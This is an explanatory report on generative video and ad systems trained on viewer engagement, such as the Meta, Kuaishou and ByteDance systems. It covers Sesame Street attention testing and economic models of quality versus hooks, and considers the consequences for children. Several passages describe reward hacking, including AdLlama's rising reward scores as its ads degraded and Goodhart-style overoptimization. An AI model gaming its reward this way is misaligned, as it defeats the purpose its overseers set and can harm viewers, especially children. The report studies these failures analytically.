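# Generative Content Tuned on the Engagement of Young Audiences: How It Works, What Can Go Wrong, and How It Could Be Governed

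## What does it mean to tune content on viewers' reactions?

Generative content tuned on the engagement of young audiences is AI-generated material that changes from one round to the next according to how viewers under 18 react to it. It combines two older practices. For about twenty years, video platforms such as YouTube and Instagram have used viewers' reactions to choose which existing videos to show. For much longer, makers of children's television have tested programmes on children and reworked the parts that failed to hold their attention. Generative models can now make the videos as well, so viewers' reactions can change the next video without a production team having to rework it.

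### Signals, scores and rewards

Suppose a four-year-old with a tablet watches all of a ten-second cartoon in which a dog chases a ball down some stairs. She plays it twice more and comes back to the app after lunch. The app logs her watch time, the replays and the return visit. Recorded reactions like these, along with clicks and likes, are called engagement signals. They don't directly measure whether she understood the cartoon or whether it did her any good. At best they are proxies, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for what one wants.

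The oldest use of these signals online is ranking, the choosing and ordering of items that already exist. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method. The system turns the viewer u and each video i into lists of numbers, and a function f(u, i) scores how well the two lists match. One common training rule compares a video the child watched with one she did not, and gives the model a penalty of −log σ(f(watched) − f(not watched)), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the model scores the dog cartoon 2.0 and an ignored train cartoon 0.5, the penalty is about 0.2. With the scores swapped, it would be about 1.7, and training would make a larger adjustment towards the right order. Once trained, the system scores every candidate video and shows the child the top few.

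A generator is a model, or a chain of models, that produces new text, images, audio or video. If someone asks for a cartoon of a dog chasing a ball, it makes a new one. On its own, it has no connection to the four-year-old's reactions. Engineers can add that connection with a reward model, a second model trained to predict how well an output will score. After training on thousands of cartoons and the watch time of each, the reward model can estimate the watch time of a cartoon that no child has seen.

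Reinforcement learning uses the estimate to train the generator. The generator makes a batch of cartoons, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the generator's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make cartoons like the high-scoring ones more likely. After enough rounds, the same request may produce a different dog, perhaps with bigger eyes or a louder bark, because those features were associated with longer viewing in the data.

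The reward model's estimate could be wrong. A company can check it with an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users. Software randomly assigns some children to see the old dog and others to see the new one. Without random assignment, the new dog might seem to do better only because it was released on a Saturday morning.

### Four degrees of feedback

In a closed loop, viewers' reactions to one round of content shape the next. Their influence varies considerably, and it is useful to distinguish four degrees: ranking a fixed pool, makers studying their metrics, a human-run loop with generative tools, and a trained loop.

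In ranking, the model chooses only which videos to show and in what order, within goals that the company's engineers have set. It can respond within seconds, in time for the next video. The child may see the dog cartoon sooner, or five times, but the cartoon itself does not change. The effects can still be worth a lot to a platform. According to TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026), Meta told investors that its largest ranking update yet for Reels, Instagram's short videos, had raised the number of sessions by 0.15 percent. More than half of the recommended content was less than a day old, over twice the share of a year earlier. Those figures are for Instagram's users in general, not for young users specifically. They also show that a "fixed" pool may be refilled every day, although the ranker itself cannot add to it.

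Makers who study their metrics can add to it. *How Moonbug Uses Data and Insights to Launch New Kids' Shows* (Orsini, 2020), an interview with the London company behind the nursery-rhyme series CoComelon, gives an example. Moonbug had bought a series about a little girl who liked to ride a bus. The original creators treated the girl as the main character, but videos featuring the yellow bus kept doing better on the platform, so Moonbug gave the bus its own show. Staff chose the bus's colour using data on what children watched, and gave it a digger for a friend because people often searched for diggers and few children's shows had one. The interview appeared on the blog of a firm that sold Moonbug some of that data and so had an interest in making the data sound decisive. Moonbug's head of video labs insisted in the interview that the company was not just a "data machine". People make the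 decisions in this process. They can change characters, colours and plots, but each change needs animators and a budget, and each round of feedback and changes probably takes weeks or months.

In a human-run loop, a person still decides what to change, but most of the production cost is gone. Somebody prompts a generator for ten versions of the dog cartoon, posts them, looks up where viewers stopped watching, and rewrites the prompt. Each round might take an afternoon or a day. The person can change anything that a prompt or a format can express, and can afford to try ideas that no studio would pay for. The generator itself does not change, and would respond to the old prompt as it did before. AI-made videos already reach small children, and Tubefilter's *Moonbug’s UCLA partnership will bring more “child development research” into programs like CoComelon* (2026) mentions the worry about "AI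 slop" among toddlers.

In a trained loop, the operator uses engagement data to update the generator's own parameters, by reinforcement learning or a related method. People still choose the reward and set limits on what the generator may produce, but nobody has to make decisions about a particular cartoon. The speed depends on how fast reactions arrive and how often the operator retrains. The loop can change anything the generator is able to draw or voice, including details no producer would have thought to list, such as a rhythm of cuts or a shade of yellow. A ranker searches a given set for the item i that maximizes f(u, i), while a trained loop changes the process that produces i. Such loops already run in short-video advertising.

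### Testing children's attention before the internet

The Children's Television Workshop, which made *Sesame Street*, spent eighteen months before the first broadcast in 1969 preparing the programme and testing material on children. *Time* was therefore a little unfair to the programme when it contrasted it with Moonbug, whose use of YouTube data it presented as part of a push to take the guesswork out of children's television. In the days of *Sesame Street*, according to *Time*, adults could work hard on an idea and then find that viewers did not like it.

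In *Guidelines for better children's television programming*, Horne (1973), one of the programme's producers, described the tests. The central one was the distractor method. A single child sat three or four feet from a television in a room arranged to resemble home. A second screen of roughly the same size, about forty-five degrees to one side, showed a different colour slide every 7.5 seconds. Researchers continuously recorded whether the child's eyes were on the programme. They started the carousel of eighty slides at a different point for each child, so that a given moment of the programme did not always compete with the same picture. If many children looked away at that moment, the programme was at fault, not one unusually good slide.

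The slides were hard to ignore. Bridle (2021), in *The Great Distractor*, quotes Edward Palmer, the psychologist who devised the method, on the pictures his team chose, such as a leaf floating on rippling water, an Escher drawing, or something seen through a microscope. Any picture would do as long as it was novel.

Before the first season, average attention scores for the films ranged from 44 percent for *Two Knots* to 92 percent for *Animal*. In a later episode, show 167, three animated pieces about the letter V each ran twice and held the children's attention better the second time; one rose from 60 percent to 96. Half a century later, Moonbug's head of brand similarly told Orsini that small children want to see again what they have already seen.

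The producers used the results to decide which segments to cut, fix or repeat. Palmer recalled, in the interview that Bridle quotes, that after the third or fourth season a segment rarely scored below 85 percent, and that the team would fix one that scored 50 or 60. "We had a mechanism to identify the fittest and decide what should survive," he said. The researcher Lang Rust worked out which features went with high and low scores. Horne lists five that raised attention: action that moves the plot, strong rhythm with rhyme, children on screen, one character correcting another, and repeated attempts at a goal. Three others lowered it, including a lone character standing still and telling the audience something. Rust's method predicted a new segment's score by counting the features of each kind and, if they balanced, looking at the segment before it. The predictions held up reasonably well with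 new children and three new shows. The method was in effect a reward model on paper, with writers as the generator.

The Workshop resembled an early, slower Moonbug, but it also tested whether children had learned anything, separately from whether they were watching. In December 1970 its researchers showed 26 children aged three to five some short films about cooperation, featuring a couple named Larry and Phyllis. The children were interested and mildly amused, though most also had what the researchers' memo, which Horne reprints, called a "Zombie reaction". When asked afterwards, they showed no understanding of cooperation, and many could not remember the word. An attention score alone would have given the producers little reason to change anything, but the researchers told them in the memo to make the reason for cooperating clearer in future films and to stop garbling the word for laughs.

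Something similar happened on *The Electric Company*, the Workshop's reading programme. In a regular sketch, two faces looked at each other while letters came out of their mouths and met in the middle to form a word. Eye tracking showed that children were watching the faces and ignoring the letters, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch and Learn*. The producers turned the faces into silhouettes, and the children began to look at the words. The Educational Testing Service, an outside body, separately measured what viewers had learned over the first two seasons.

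The Workshop still cared about attention. Horne acknowledges that appeal came first, that the team sometimes taught less efficiently to keep viewers, and that it could include a segment that taught little if it kept children watching for the next one. But the programme also had written teaching goals, such as "The child can recite the alphabet", and a segment could fail to meet them even if children watched it closely.

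In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Moonbug brought children into a London studio once a month, one at a time, and showed them a few episodes. For those over two, it used its own version of the distractor, called the "Distractatron". The Intrinsic Perspective's *stop speedrunning to a dystopia* quotes the report's description of the device. A small screen a few feet from the main one plays a loop of dull everyday scenes, such as a man pouring coffee or somebody having a haircut, each for about twenty seconds, and an observer notes each time the child looks at it. Palmer's slides were meant to tempt children away, whereas the Distractatron is deliberately dull, so a child who turns to it has probably already lost interest in the episode. Scores from the two devices would therefore not be comparable, even if Moonbug published its own.

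It is less clear what Moonbug did with the notes. According to *‘CoComelon’ turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren’t addictive* (2026), the purpose was to make the shows as attention-grabbing as possible. A blog post, *Let’s Talk About Cocomelon*, claims that the company paused the video whenever a child looked away and tried changes, such as a brighter colour or a yellow bus instead of a blue one, until the child kept watching. This story seems to have been exaggerated in retelling, since Moonbug's staff told Orsini that the yellow bus came from platform data, not from a child in a studio. It is safe to say only that Moonbug measured, moment by moment, when children's attention lapsed and used this in developing its shows.

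Moonbug does have educational aims. In 2020 it was already working from a chart of life skills by age, and it has since developed four learning principles with the Center for Scholars & Storytellers, a research centre based at UCLA. *Building Learning Principles for Preschool Video* describes the centre's several years of work with the company's creative teams and its review of research on how young children learn from media. This is a serious effort, but such principles guide what a team makes, whereas the Larry and Phyllis test was meant to find out what a child had taken from the finished film.

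### Which children

Preschoolers, children under 13 and teenagers differ enough that a finding about one group may not hold for another. Horne noted that preschoolers have trouble telling important things on a screen from incidental detail. Teenagers can follow a plot, can usually recognise an advertisement, and care what their friends have liked. Legal protections also vary by age. American federal privacy law generally requires a parent's consent before an online service aimed at children collects personal data from a child under 13, and other rules cover everyone under 18.

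No public account describes a generator trained on the reactions of any of these groups. The parts exist separately. Advertising systems learn from the general public, and studios have observed children watching television since the 1960s. What would happen if someone combined these methods to train a generator on young viewers' reactions?

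## How do systems that generate videos from engagement data work?

The best-documented trained loops make advertisements. Advertising suits the method because a platform can count clicks soon after an ad appears, knows what advertisers will pay for them, and can randomly show different versions to similar people. Engineers at Meta, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and Kuaishou (a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users) have described systems they put into live use. Meta's system is the simplest and writes only text, but the two video systems build on the same steps.

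### Turning clicks into a reward

A bookshop advertising on Facebook can write a sentence or two inviting people to visit and ask Meta's Text Generation tool for other wordings. The shop picks up to five versions, and Meta's delivery software shows the best performers more often. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate a set of curated ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor, AdLlama, which Meta trained on clicks.

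The clicks came from ads that people had written. Before the tool existed, many advertisers wrote several versions of an ad's text and let Meta test them with the same picture, title and target audience. If one version did better, the reason was probably its wording or luck. The Meta team made about seven million pairs from versions with at least 2,000 views each, and marked the version in each pair with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the winner.

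The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes an advertiser's request x and a proposed text y and gives the text a score, r(x, y). The probability that text A will beat text B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ is the function from the ranking rule described earlier. A text that scores 2 has a 73 percent chance of beating one that scores 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners more probable. The team also tried a model that predicted each text's click-through rate directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.

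On new pairs, the reward model picked the winner about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. This small advantage can be enough to train a generator because reinforcement learning applies the reward model to a great many texts. Its random errors tend to cancel out, while a consistent preference, perhaps for opening with a question, pushes the generator in the same direction every time, even if that preference is mistaken.

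In the final stage, reinforcement learning adjusts AdLlama to raise the average value of

r(x, y) − β · KL(new, original) − α · length(y)

over many requests and the texts that AdLlama writes for them. The first term is the predicted appeal of the text. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different texts have moved from those of the imitation model it started from. This penalty discourages AdLlama from drifting into strange language that happens to score well. The last term penalizes length, because the model otherwise tended to write too much. The constants β and α set the size of the two penalties. If α were 0.002, for example, a text of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) would lose 0.4 points, and a 60-token text with slightly less predicted appeal could come out ahead.

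Even with the penalties, after a certain number of training steps the reward model's scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises the measured reward in ways that defeat the reward's purpose. In response, the team went back to an earlier saved version of the ad-generating model, which it chose using a small round of human ratings and a second reward model trained on different data.

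Meta then ran an A/B test from 16 February to 25 April 2024, randomly giving 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the best imitation model. The click-through rate was about 3.3 percent with AdLlama and 3.1 percent with the imitation model, a relative increase of 6.7 percent. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred (p = 0.0296). The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of less than 1 percent to about 13 percent, so the evidence that AdLlama helped is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of improvement.

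It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5 percent more variations of their ads, which gave Meta's delivery software more versions to choose from. That alone could have raised the click-through rate somewhat.

AdLlama had only one round of training, on reactions to ads that people had written. It did not learn from reactions to its own ads, although Jiang and colleagues propose this as a next step. An advertiser also had to approve each text before anyone else saw it. AdLlama therefore shows how engagement data can update a generator's parameters, but it is not a complete feedback loop.

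### From predicted interests to a video

Kuaishou's system, published in June 2026, completes the loop and makes videos. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when no existing video matches what a viewer wants, a ranking system can only offer the nearest one. Kuaishou's system instead predicts what the viewer wants and generates a video to match.

The system needs a way to describe videos that do not exist yet. A model first converts each existing video into two sets of numbers, one for its content (the things and topics in it) and one for its creative style (including its rhythm and atmosphere). Each number is one of 8,192 possible values. In each set, the first number gives a rough description, and each later one corrects what the earlier ones missed. Two ads for the same brand of nappies, one calm and one frantic, should therefore have similar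 content numbers but different style numbers.

A second model predicts the codes of the video that a viewer is likely to want next, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its inputs are the viewer's past behaviour and a profile that includes age, gender, region and type of device. It trains continuously on the platform's logs of views, clicks, watch time and purchases. Kuaishou's system can use the predicted codes to look up an existing video, as an ordinary recommender could, or to generate a new one.

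A language model turns the order into written instructions for each shot, including the scene, camera movement and pacing. It learned to do this by imitating scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for existing videos. For ads, the model also receives product information. Another language model, prompted to play three roles in turn, then plans the pictures, the sound, and finally the subtitles, effects and call to action. It uses video generators and audio tools to produce these, and can revise the result up to twice. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the result is an ad tailored to a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in baby care and good-value shopping.

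Reinforcement learning trains the models that predict the codes, write the instructions and plan the video. Each candidate y earns the reward

R(y) = F(y) − λₐ · max(0, τₐ − A(y)) − λ_q · max(0, τ_q − Q(y))

F is viewer feedback, which combines recorded clicks, likes, saves and purchases with estimates from the platform's ranking models, because real reactions are rare and arrive late. A is how well the video matches the predicted interests, and Q is its quality. Each τ is a minimum score, and each λ sets the penalty for scoring below it.

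Suppose the minimum for quality is 0.7, λ_q is 2, and two videos both match the viewer's interests well enough to avoid a penalty. The first has a feedback score of 0.9 but a quality of only 0.6, so its reward is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. The second has a feedback score of 0.8 and a quality of 0.75, so its reward is the full 0.8, which is higher. Raising the second video's quality to 0.95 would not increase its reward, because once a video meets the minimums, only a higher feedback score can do that.

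The minimums are fairly demanding. For the model that plans the video, they are 1.1 standard deviations above the average score before reinforcement learning. If those scores followed a bell curve, only about one in seven of the earlier videos would have passed. If too many videos fall short during training, the system automatically raises λ. The quality minimum applies only to the planning model, not to the models that predict the codes or write the instructions.

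The quality score covers how the video looks, how well the sound matches the picture, and the effects, including subtitles and on-screen buttons. It does not cover whether the video is true or suitable for the person watching it.

### Hiding the wait

Predicting a viewer's codes takes about 100 milliseconds, and writing the instructions takes about 2.5 seconds. Planning and making the video takes about 180 seconds, which is too long to wait between clips. Kuaishou therefore makes the videos in the background and stores them by code. If the store has a video with the predicted content and style, the viewer gets it at once. If it has the right content only in a different style, the viewer gets that version. If the content is missing too, the viewer gets the video with the nearest codes. In both cases, the system adds the missing video to the queue to be made.

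A viewer may therefore see a video that the system made after predicting the same codes for somebody else. Often no such video will exist yet, since even two numbers from a list of 8,192 allow 67 million combinations. The system makes videos for predicted tastes that many people may share, starting with the more popular ones, so the videos are less personal than the term "personalized video" suggests. Showing one video to many viewers also keeps costs down.

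In live tests, the full system earned 5.462 percent more advertising revenue than Kuaishou's older recommender and 1.870 percent more than a stronger, newer one. The results suggest that generated video accounts for only part of the 1.870 percent, although Cheng and colleagues attribute all of it to generated video. Adding the new codes to the stronger recommender raised revenue by 0.902 percent while it chose only from existing videos. Everything else, including the generated videos and the new reward, added a little under one percentage point, which could still be worth a lot of money on a platform of this size. Cheng and colleagues do not report how long the test ran, how many people it included or whether the difference was statistically significant.

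### Twelve versions of each advertisement

ByteDance's system, published in September 2026, finds out more directly what viewers respond to. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song et al., 2026) describes a model that works in two stages. It first reviews information about a product and the advertiser's existing footage, then chooses from more than a dozen strategies that ByteDance's advertising experts have defined. These include replacing the music, recombining old clips, and borrowing the storyline of a successful ad for another product. In the second stage, the model writes a detailed plan, which ByteDance's video generator and editing software carry out.

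At first the model imitated a larger one. To find out which of its choices worked, ByteDance reserved part of TikTok's advertising traffic for an experiment. The system made twelve videos for each product and showed them at random, bypassing the usual ranking software. Otherwise, a video might have collected more clicks only because the ranker had shown it to a better audience. The team counted a video's results only after it had at least 1,000 views. It then paired the videos with the highest and lowest click-through rates in each group, and collected a million such pairs in a month.

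The reward model that ByteDance trained on these pairs picked the winner 60.85 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 56.55 percent with only the visual features of the videos and 58.43 percent with sound added. The rest of the improvement came from descriptions of the story and of advertising features such as the opening hook and the product's selling points. Bu and colleagues also observed that ads tended to do better when their cuts fell on the beat of the music.

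They suggest that accuracy is still moderate partly because the reward model has no information about individual viewers. Chance may be another reason. Suppose all twelve videos had a true click-through rate of 3 percent, about the same as in Meta's test. After 1,000 views each, the best and worst would typically differ by about 1.8 percentage points through chance alone. Some of the million "winners" were therefore probably no better than the videos they beat.

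### Clicks and human standards

A video can attract clicks and still be misleading or badly made, so ByteDance trained a second reward model on human judgements. Its advertising experts wrote standards that included whether a video was coherent, consistent with the product and pleasant to look at. The standards also covered how strongly the video grabbed attention, so they were not entirely separate from engagement. Three people compared each pair of videos, and the team kept 10,000 pairs on which all three agreed.

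This second model matched the human judges' choices on 69.5 percent of new pairs, but it correctly predicted which video would get more clicks only 53.3 percent of the time. The features that these experts valued therefore had little to do with what viewers clicked on. Bu and colleagues suspect that most of the videos were already good enough, and that other factors decided which did better. Either way, a company could not use clicks to identify the videos that met its own standards.

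ByteDance used the data to train the generator in two steps. The first, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the choices behind the high-click video in each pair more likely and those behind the low-click video less likely. The second is a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization, in which the model writes eight plans for the same product and the system makes and scores a video from each. Training then favours the plans that scored above the group's average.

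The team compared different rewards for this second step. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each version's video beat one from the original imitation model, according to the two reward models.

| Training | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on human standards |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO only | 54.18% | 49.48% |
| DPO, then click reward | 61.04% | 51.74% |
| DPO, then human-standards reward | 50.78% | 60.24% |
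| DPO, then a 60:40 mix of the two | 60.52% | 55.86% |

Each reward mainly improved its own score. Training on clicks raised predicted clicks to 61.04 percent but left the videos only slightly ahead on human standards. Training on human standards did the reverse. Training on a mix of the two kept about 95 percent of the gain in predicted clicks over an even split, and 57 percent of the gain on human standards. This is encouraging because the company gave up very little predicted engagement to get noticeably better videos by its own standards.

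However, the comparison has an important weakness: the videos were scored by the same reward models that had supplied the training rewards, so a generator that had learned to exploit those models' mistakes would also have done well in this table. Bu and colleagues did not test the four versions separately on live viewers or ask people to compare the videos each version produced.

They did test the finished system on TikTok. The original imitation model had already raised the click-through rate by 3.48 percent over ByteDance's earlier, mostly manual method. Training on feedback raised it by a further 2.72 percent. The share of clicks that led to a purchase or another action the advertiser wanted rose by 2.63 percent, which suggests that the extra clicks did not come simply from misleading people. The total value of these actions, measured by what advertisers had bid for them, rose by 9.61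 percent.

These results show that feedback from real viewers can improve a video generator by commercial measures. But the published account, like Kuaishou's, omits the length of the test, the number of viewers and any measure of statistical significance. ByteDance also ran the test on traffic it had reserved for the experiment, so the improvement might be different when the videos have to compete for traffic as usual.

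### What the feedback can change

In both video systems, training changes the models that plan a video and write its instructions, but not the video generators those models call to produce the images. Viewers' reactions can therefore influence the story, the pace, the music and much else, but only in ways that a plan can express. ByteDance's list of strategies narrows the choices further. Also training the video generator on viewers' reactions could allow finer changes, though it would need far more computing power and would probably be harder to keep stable.

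The basic method does not require the videos to be ads. Cheng and colleagues designed their instruction model to work also for ordinary videos, without product information, although they tested the full system only on advertising. Jiang and colleagues suggest that online learning platforms could generate lessons guided by students' test scores and engagement data. This is the closest any of the three papers comes to discussing children.

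None of these papers reports results for viewers under 18 or states whether the tests included any. Kuaishou's system uses age as an input, so it could learn to make different videos for teenagers and adults if its data includes teenagers. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether it does. The law may limit a company's use of minors' data for this purpose.

The papers measure clicks, purchases, revenue and reviewers' opinions, but not wellbeing or long-term effects. Kuaishou's twenty reviewers included engineers, product managers and advertising clients. Meta's test lasted ten weeks, but it tracked advertisers' results, not whether the people who saw the ads were glad they had clicked or whether they grew tired of Facebook.

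Advertisers can partly check clicks against purchases, since a misleading ad might attract many clicks but few sales. A cartoon for a four-year-old has no obvious equivalent, because the platform logs no later event that shows whether the child understood it.

### Feeds of AI-made clips

Outside advertising, the best-known feeds of generated video work differently. Meta's Vibes, which first appeared inside the Meta AI app, is a feed of short AI-generated videos that people can create and share. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) described opening the app in October 2025 and finding a breakdancing mouse with 1,000 likes, followed by a tidal wave, a waving cat and Jesus handing out fish.

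Meta was testing a separate Vibes app by February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). Meta claimed "strong early traction" for Vibes but would not share specific numbers, according to TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos*.

There is no public evidence that reactions to videos on Meta's Vibes or Sora's feed train the models that make them. From what has been disclosed, both are feeds of AI-made clips for which users write the prompts. If a user sees that a dancing mouse got 1,000 likes and asks for a dancing hamster, the loop is human-run because a person is responding to the likes. These feeds could supply data for a trained loop, since they record both the prompts and the reactions.

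Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has become more ambitious about generated content. In 2025 he said that AI would "add yet another huge corpus of content" for Meta's recommendation systems to draw on, according to a news report reposted as techyes' *Mark zuckerberg meta earnings q4 2025*. On the earnings call of 28 January 2026, he predicted a "major AI acceleration" (Goldman, 2026, *Meta beats on Q4 revenue*). He also talked on that call about feeds that would "generate great personalized content", according to the same repost.

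On 7 July, Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* presented the company's new generators and said that Muse Image could draw on Instagram "for social context". On the 29 July earnings call, Zuckerberg said that the two models would add "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what people could already see from friends and creators (transcript, Meta, 2026).

That promise doesn't specify how Meta would personalize the videos. Meta could train the generator on viewers' reactions, as Kuaishou and ByteDance do. It could also leave the generator's parameters unchanged and automatically add a description of each viewer to its prompts. If someone watched every video about dogs, the next prompt would include a dog. This would also be a closed loop and would be easier to build than one that trains the generator, but outsiders might find it difficult to tell the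 two apart.

Meta credits better ranking for the recent rise in time spent on Instagram, as Mehrotra reported in *Meta used AI to make your Instagram feed harder to quit* (2026). Meta has not published a comparable result for generated videos in its feeds, and neither Kuaishou nor ByteDance has reported whether its generated ads affect how long people stay.

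## Why does it matter that the pool of videos is no longer fixed?

As a ranking system improves, it gradually runs out of better videos to show, but a generator can keep making more of whatever held viewers' attention before. The companies that run such systems have not published long-run results, so the reasons to expect this to matter come mostly from theory and simulation.

### Picking the best video and moving the average

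Suppose a pool of cartoons would hold a child's attention for 30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the watch times follow a bell curve. A perfect ranker would pick the cartoon she would watch longest. On average, that cartoon's watch time would be about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in a pool of 10, 2.51 in a pool of 100 and 3.24 in a pool of 1,000. She would therefore watch it for about 45, 55 and 62 seconds, respectively. Even with a million cartoons, she would watch the best one for only about 79 seconds. The best cartoon's lead over the average grows roughly with √(2 log n), where n is the size of the pool, so each tenfold increase in the pool adds less than the one before.

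Now suppose a generator learns to make cartoons that keep her watching for an average of 50 seconds, with the same spread. The best of only ten new cartoons would keep her watching for about 65 seconds, longer than the best of the 1,000 old ones.

The bell curve may slightly understate how well the ranker does. If a few videos are enormous hits, as often happens online, enlarging the pool keeps improving the ranker's results for longer.

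How might a generator move its average? One way is to retrain it on the outputs that people pick. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, the user enlarges a favourite, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when each new model trains on such picks. If users choose among many candidates, with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the appeal of output x, the share of x in the next model's output is

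p_new(x) = p_old(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

If one output has one more unit of appeal than another, each round therefore multiplies how common it is relative to the other by 2.7. If appeal follows a standard normal curve and the model learns perfectly, each round moves the whole curve up by one standard deviation. After five rounds, the average output would be slightly more appealing than the expected best of a million originals.

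Appeal can't keep rising forever. Ferbach and colleagues assume that it has a maximum, and they prove that the loop converges on the most appealing outputs the first model could already produce, losing variety along the way. Outputs that the first model would have produced once in a million attempts can therefore become routine. Mixing real data into each round keeps the model closer to its starting point, although average appeal still rises.

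### Cheaper quality and cheaper hooks

Longer watching might be good or bad for the child, depending on how the maker achieved it. Suppose a maker chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of hooks, g. Quality is whatever benefits the viewer, such as a story she can follow. Hooks hold her attention without benefiting her, for example by cutting away every time the dog is about to reach the ball. The maker maximizes

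q + g − (a·q² + b·g²)/2

where q + g is engagement, and a and b determine how expensive quality and hooks are. Adding quality stops being worthwhile when 1 − a·q = 0, so the maker chooses q = 1/a, and by the same reasoning g = 1/b. Let the viewer's benefit be q − g²/2, so that a few hooks do little harm and many do a lot.

| Costs | Quality | Hooks | Engagement | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
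| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −6 |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

When quality and hooks both become cheaper, but hooks by more, the viewer ends up much worse off even though quality doubles, whereas she gains when only quality becomes cheaper. Engagement rises in both cases, so a company that tracked only engagement could not tell them apart.

The size of the loss depends on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the hooks. If harm were only g/2, the three benefits would be 0.5, 0 and 1.5. Their order would be the same, but the bad case would be much milder.

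Generative tools probably make it cheaper to produce both hooks and material that children understand, because they cut the cost of animation and voices, which good and bad programmes both need. However, a system trained on watch time gets data on hooks from every view, whereas finding out whether a child understood something takes a separate test, like the one the Children's Television Workshop ran on its cooperation films. This is a reason to expect the cost of hooks to fall faster, but neither cost has been measured.

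### Viewers who can leave

The viewer in this example keeps watching even when her benefit is −6. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) instead assumes that viewers leave once watching makes them worse off than doing something else. In its model, two or more creators choose how much to invest in quality and in "gaming tricks", the paper's term for hooks. The platform then shows each viewer the most engaging item she is willing to watch.

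The second row of the table changes considerably when the viewer can leave. The maker must now keep q at or above g²/2, and the best choice within that limit is about 2.4 units of quality and 2.2 of hooks. Engagement falls from 6 to 4.6, and the viewer's benefit rises from −6 to zero. The maker uses fewer hooks and improves quality because the viewer will put up with the hooks only if the quality is high enough.

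Immorlica and colleagues likewise find that content with more tricks tends to have more quality. They looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, using a tweet's apparent anger as a proxy for tricks and its number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement. This result does not strongly support the theory, since people may like an angry tweet because it is angry.

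Viewers do not necessarily gain from the extra quality. In the model's main example, a viewer's utility is q − g/t + α, where q is the video's quality, g is its level of tricks, t is her tolerance for tricks, and α is what she gets from a video made with no effort. If tricks cost nothing and all viewers are alike, competing creators add tricks until utility falls to zero. If the platform instead recommended videos at random, creators would have no reason to add tricks or quality, and the viewer would get α, so she would be better off whenever α is positive.

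Engagement ranking does no harm by some measures and under certain conditions:

- If α is zero or negative, engagement ranking and random recommendations both leave viewers with zero utility.
- If viewers are alike and tricks are free, viewers get as much quality as they would if the platform ranked by quality directly. Making tricks more expensive lowers quality, because creators spend more of their effort on tricks.
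- If there are two types of viewer with fairly similar tolerance, engagement ranking can leave viewers better off than random recommendations. This is probably because a video that keeps the less tolerant type leaves the other with something to spare.

Whether any of this applies to young audiences depends on their ability to leave. A teenager who feels that an app is wasting her evening can close it, though she may find that hard. A four-year-old is unlikely to judge that a cartoon is doing her no good, and an adult who could judge may not be watching. The calculation without an exit may therefore be more realistic for her. This is an inference from the model's assumptions, as the model was not built or tested with children in mind.

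### Goodhart's law and over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) states Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It also discusses four variants of the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

In the regressional variant, the measure contains noise. If benefit and luck account for equal shares of the variation in watch time, a cartoon that scores 3 units above average should bring only 1.5 units of extra benefit on average, but a higher score still indicates a better cartoon.

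The extremal variant, in which a pattern that holds among ordinary videos breaks down outside their range, can do real damage. For example, children might follow a story better when a cartoon dog barks a little louder, but the generator might keep raising the volume long after this stops helping. A fixed pool gives some protection because a ranker can only choose from videos that already exist, which limits how loud the barking can get.

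In the causal variant, something else produces both the score and the benefit. Children may watch longer and learn more when a parent sits with them and explains the story. A generator that finds another way to lengthen watch time does not make a parent sit down and explain the story. Finally, in the adversarial variant, the system being trained manipulates the measure.

Gao and colleagues measured how a score diverges from the goal behind it during training. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from the gold model, then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell while the smaller models' scores continued to rise.

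When the team simply picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this α has nothing to do with the viewer's utility above). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has disappeared. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with β·log d in place of β·d.

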